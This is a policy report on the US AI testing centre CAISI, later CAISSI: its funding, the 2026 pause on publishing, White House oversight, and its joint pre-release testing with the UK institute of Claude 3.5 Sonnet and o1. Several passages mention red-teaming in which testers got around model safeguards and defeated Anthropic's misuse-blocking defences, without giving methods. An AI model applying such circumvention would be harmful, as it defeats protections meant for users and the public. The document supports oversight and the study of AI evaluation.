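CAISI's budget had barely changed by fiscal year 2026. Congress set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research that year, but only "up to" $10 million of it for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. That $10 million was about 0.5% of NIST's funding, which U.S. House members (2026) put at $1.85 billion in a letter asking for full funding of NIST's AI work. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brought CAISI's total for the year to about $15 million. Transformer estimated that the UK institute had almost six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff.

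In Congress, the proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and commission a study on moving it out of NIST. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license the organisations that audit AI models. Putting CAISI in law would make it harder for an administration to dismantle, but the first bill would leave its work mostly unchanged, and companies and other agencies would still not have to act on its findings.

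### Whether the centre stopped publishing

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a second route for testing models. It called for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities, and a voluntary arrangement that would give the government up to 30 days with a new model before its wider release. The Congressional Research Service lists the National Security Agency as the lead for these tasks and does not include NIST among the responsible agencies. However, NIST has a role in a related framework for companies to disclose their models.

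A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's account, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials were increasingly worried that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That worry is a sensible reason to withhold technical details, but a weaker one for withholding whole reports. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort". Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

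Members of both parties criticized the pause. Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish again where possible, arguing that its public reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August, Democratic congressman Ro Khanna pressed Lutnick about a narrower omission, citing reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included findings on propaganda and censorship. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study both and publish as appropriate (Khanna, 2026).

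By November, the claim had broadened. Garance Burke of the Associated Press wrote in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The publications list on NIST's website contradicts this if "research" means all of the centre's work. After the June instruction, the centre published assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and a joint assessment with the UK institute of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Under its newest name, it also released guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and evaluation. On 24 November, after Burke's article, it released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) as a draft for public comment. "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from a model's help, for example in making a weapon.

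The claim is better supported for American models. The list includes no new assessment of one since June, and even before the pause CAISI's own published assessments had mostly concerned Chinese models. Anyone can download and test those, because their developers release the weights. The pause matters most for unreleased American models, because outsiders depend on what the government and the developers choose to disclose about them.

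### A new name and a line to the White House

In autumn 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost word for word the one Lutnick issued in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

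A change in who directs the staff may matter more. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November, two former government officials told Burke that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices.

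Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might alter or soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, both of which it had lacked inside NIST. The White House did not answer Burke's specific questions about CAISSI. An administration official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI. That is plausible after the confusion over Mythos, but one of their new managers would be Cairncross, one of the officials who told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews in June.

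## How the two institutes worked together

When Raimondo announced the American institute at Bletchley, she also committed it to "a formal partnership" with the British one. Each country had something the other needed. Most of the leading developers were American, so British testers would depend on companies that answered to another government. The UK had more money for testing and had started sooner. The AI Security Institute later recounted that British researchers had tested a frontier model before release by early 2024, and that the Chancellor mentioned the test in the Budget. The US institute had no access agreement with any developer yet.

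### The memorandum of 1 April 2024

Raimondo and Donelan signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024, and it took effect immediately. Such memorandums record what governments intend to do, usually without legally binding them. The next day the UK government published a summary of the memorandum's "key elements", *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). Neither this summary nor the American press release reproduces the full text, and the summary does not cover who would pay for joint work or how either side could withdraw.

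The institutes intended to develop "a shared approach to model evaluations", including methods, infrastructure and processes. This was the most practical of the clauses, because two teams need compatible tools to repeat or combine each other's tests. As a result, by the end of 2024 US testers were running a public set of cyber challenges on Inspect, a testing framework that the British institute had built and released publicly. Several other national institutes have also adopted Inspect, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

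They also planned at least one joint test of "a publicly accessible model", a cautious target because such a test needs no developer's permission. In October and November 2024, the two institutes and their counterpart in Singapore tested a model that fits this description, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for download. They used three existing benchmarks, and their experts met weekly to discuss the work. According to NIST, the participants accepted that some of the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much about the model, because they mainly wanted to practise testing together. The exercise was a pilot for an international network of safety institutes, which grew partly out of the British and American example.

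The clause on sharing information covers the full range of the institutes' activities, but it allows sharing only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". A developer that let one institute test an unreleased model could therefore require secrecy by contract, and the other institute would then learn nothing from the test. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* was worded less cautiously. It promised that both countries would share "vital information" about the capabilities and risks of AI models, and that the institutes would work together "seamlessly".

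The institutes agreed only to "explore" staff exchanges. They would also collaborate on technical research, partly to bring the two countries' policies closer together.

Under the last part of the memorandum, both governments would seek similar partnerships with other countries and work on international standards for safety testing. The US was already seeking such partnerships. Later that week, the European Commission planned to set out how its AI Office would cooperate with the US institute, according to Science|Business. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, head of the AI company Iris.ai, warned that leaving other voices out could lead to "fragmented approaches" across the major regions.

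The memorandum gave neither institute any power over companies and did not create a common regulator. Each institute still had to negotiate its own access to each developer's models. In a written statement on 16 April, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), Donelan told Parliament that the institutes were already aligning their scientific approaches and would be well placed to evaluate the next generation of models. But they could not jointly test models before release until August, when the US institute signed its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST, the US institute planned to collaborate closely with its UK counterpart in giving both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

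### Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In late 2024 the institutes used this access to test two models together, each for a limited period before its release. They published their results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, on 19 November. They published their results for OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December, on 18 December.

In the joint tests, each institute ran its own set of tests, and the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development for both models. The institutes also tested Sonnet's safeguards, and both found that users could often get around the versions they examined.

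In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software gave it a task and a list of tools, carried out each action it chose in an isolated virtual environment, and returned the result so that it could choose the next step. In the cyber challenges, the agent had to find a "flag", usually a random string of characters hidden in a target system, which made scoring automatic. o1 had ten attempts at each challenge, and the main score was the share of challenges it solved at least once. It scored 45 per cent on the American challenges, although only about 35 per cent of its individual attempts succeeded.

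The testers also ran older models, to see how much each new one added to what people could already use. They compared Sonnet with its own previous version and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. For o1, they added the upgraded Sonnet to the list. The main scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*:

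| Test | Tester | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving other AI models | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

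"Apprentice" tasks require the skills of someone with one to three years' professional experience in cybersecurity. In the American test of improving AI models, scores ran from 0 per cent for no improvement to 100 per cent for the most that humans had achieved. Developers have long since replaced both Sonnet and o1, so these figures are useful mainly as a record of how well the two governments could measure a new model in 2024.

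The institutes could not yet measure a model's abilities very precisely. On cyber tasks, the US institute put o1 ten points ahead of the best comparison model, while the UK institute put it ten points behind. Differences between their task sets explain some of this gap. The American set included three cryptography challenges that only o1 solved. The British set had just 13 apprentice-level tasks, so solving one more would raise a model's score by almost eight points, and the British testers judged that o1 was within the margin of error of the best comparison models. This is a good argument for having two institutes, since anyone who had seen only one institute's figures could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about o1.

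The same model's score could change from one report to the next. The upgraded Sonnet solved 36 per cent of the British apprentice tasks in November's results and 46 per cent in December's. Changes to the testing software might explain the difference. The o1 report's cyber summary also mistakenly lists o1 at 46 per cent, whereas the detailed results and NIST's summary page give 36.

Another problem was that the version of o1 OpenAI provided had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so the testers had to adapt their software to help it recover from mistakes. It also lacked some of the protections planned for the public version, according to the institutes' technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The institutes warned that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests. A low score could therefore mean that the model was unfinished, or that the testers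 had not had time to get its best performance.

### How the work was divided, and what it could change

The US institute relied mostly on public benchmarks that other researchers had written. The UK institute used more of its own material, including 32 privately developed challenges among its 47 cyber tasks. Outsiders can check results on a public benchmark, but a model may have seen the questions during training. Private tasks reduce that risk but require readers to trust the testers more.

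The US institute was small, but it could also draw on expertise from other government agencies that no company or foreign partner could call on. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cyber tests of o1, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

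The public learned least about the biology tests. The US institute published results from LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. Sonnet scored well below human experts on most parts of it without extra tools, but beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had tools for analysing them. The UK institute withheld its biology findings for both models, so the published results covered only half of the joint work on one of the risks that both governments considered most serious. The summaries don't include a reason, though security is the obvious one.

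The developers received the institutes' initial findings before release, so they could have acted on them. NIST's summaries do not mention anything that Anthropic or OpenAI changed or delayed in response. In the Sonnet report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) told readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release", because they had tested a narrow set of abilities over a short period and other factors would affect the actual risk. The public saw the results four weeks after Sonnet came out and 13 days after o1 did.

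There is no published evidence that the 2024 tests affected either release. Their clearest achievement was showing that two governments could get access to unreleased models from competing companies, test them in parallel and agree on what to publish.

### After the changes of government

Britain changed government in July 2024, but these tests still went ahead. Trump's return to office in January 2025 threatened the partnership more seriously, especially after Lutnick changed the US institute's name and mission. But the joint work continued and seems to have become more useful.

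In September 2025, Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that its initial consultations with the institutes had become an ongoing partnership. Both institutes now had access at various stages of a model's development, and Anthropic gave their testers internal documents and early versions of its safeguards. The teams were in touch daily during critical phases. The institutes examined several versions of a system for blocking misuse before Anthropic released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic fixed weaknesses they found, and one discovery led it to restructure its safeguards.

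This is much better evidence of influence than anything in the 2024 reports. Anthropic has an interest in appearing cooperative, but its account is more believable because it also had to admit that government testers had defeated its defences. Anthropic did not specify which institute found which weakness.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published the same day, described the company as one of the first to enter into voluntary agreements. NIST confirmed that the American centre did the work behind both companies' improvements in partnership with the British institute. The AI Security Institute said the work was meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and help developers make their systems more secure.

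Six days later, on 18 September 2025, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a broad agreement on AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing that names both institutes. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" their partnership. "Refocuses" is more accurate, since the institutes' shared mission was now "to promote secure AI innovation" by improving measurement and standards, better understanding the most advanced models, and exchanging staff. The passage about them does not mention joint tests or the broad sharing of information they had planned in 2024.

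The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* gives little basis for calling the partnership stronger. It is not legally binding and commits neither side to spending money. It covers cooperation on testing AI, but was to become operative only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade deal, a condition unrelated to AI. The governments added that they did not intend to affect existing agreements between them, which left the 2024 memorandum untouched.

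### The dispute over access in 2026

The institutes were still publishing together in 2026, when they assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3, but British access to unreleased American models was more fragile.

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic had already held back its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to some US organisations. Henry de Zoete, one of the British institute's directors, acknowledged that his testers did not have it.

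Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, also linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. If that is right, the British had lost the chance to examine those models before release but could still test the public versions.

A senior US official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing new models with partners. The official also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". The security concern is reasonable for a model that can find weaknesses in software, since defenders need time to fix them. It is less clear why it should apply to a small team of testers in an allied government, whose findings had already helped American companies strengthen their safeguards.

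The administration gave way in October. American developers could again give the British early access without coming into conflict with the White House, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters summarised and The Straits Times carried as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the Politico report on 24 September and the Telegraph report on 11 October. The real interruption was probably longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the Politico report appeared.

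The published summary of the 2024 memorandum did not rule out such a request. The two institutes had agreed to share methods and information, but the US government had not promised to let American companies share their models. The request also came from a White House office, and an understanding between two testing bodies could do little to bind the rest of the administration.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that the British institute could no longer count on privileged access, and urged it to develop work that relies less on early access, such as supporting Britain's own AI testing industry and researching ways to verify what AI systems do. A British law could require developers to give access, but Washington could still ask an American company to refuse, and the company would then have to choose which government to comply with.
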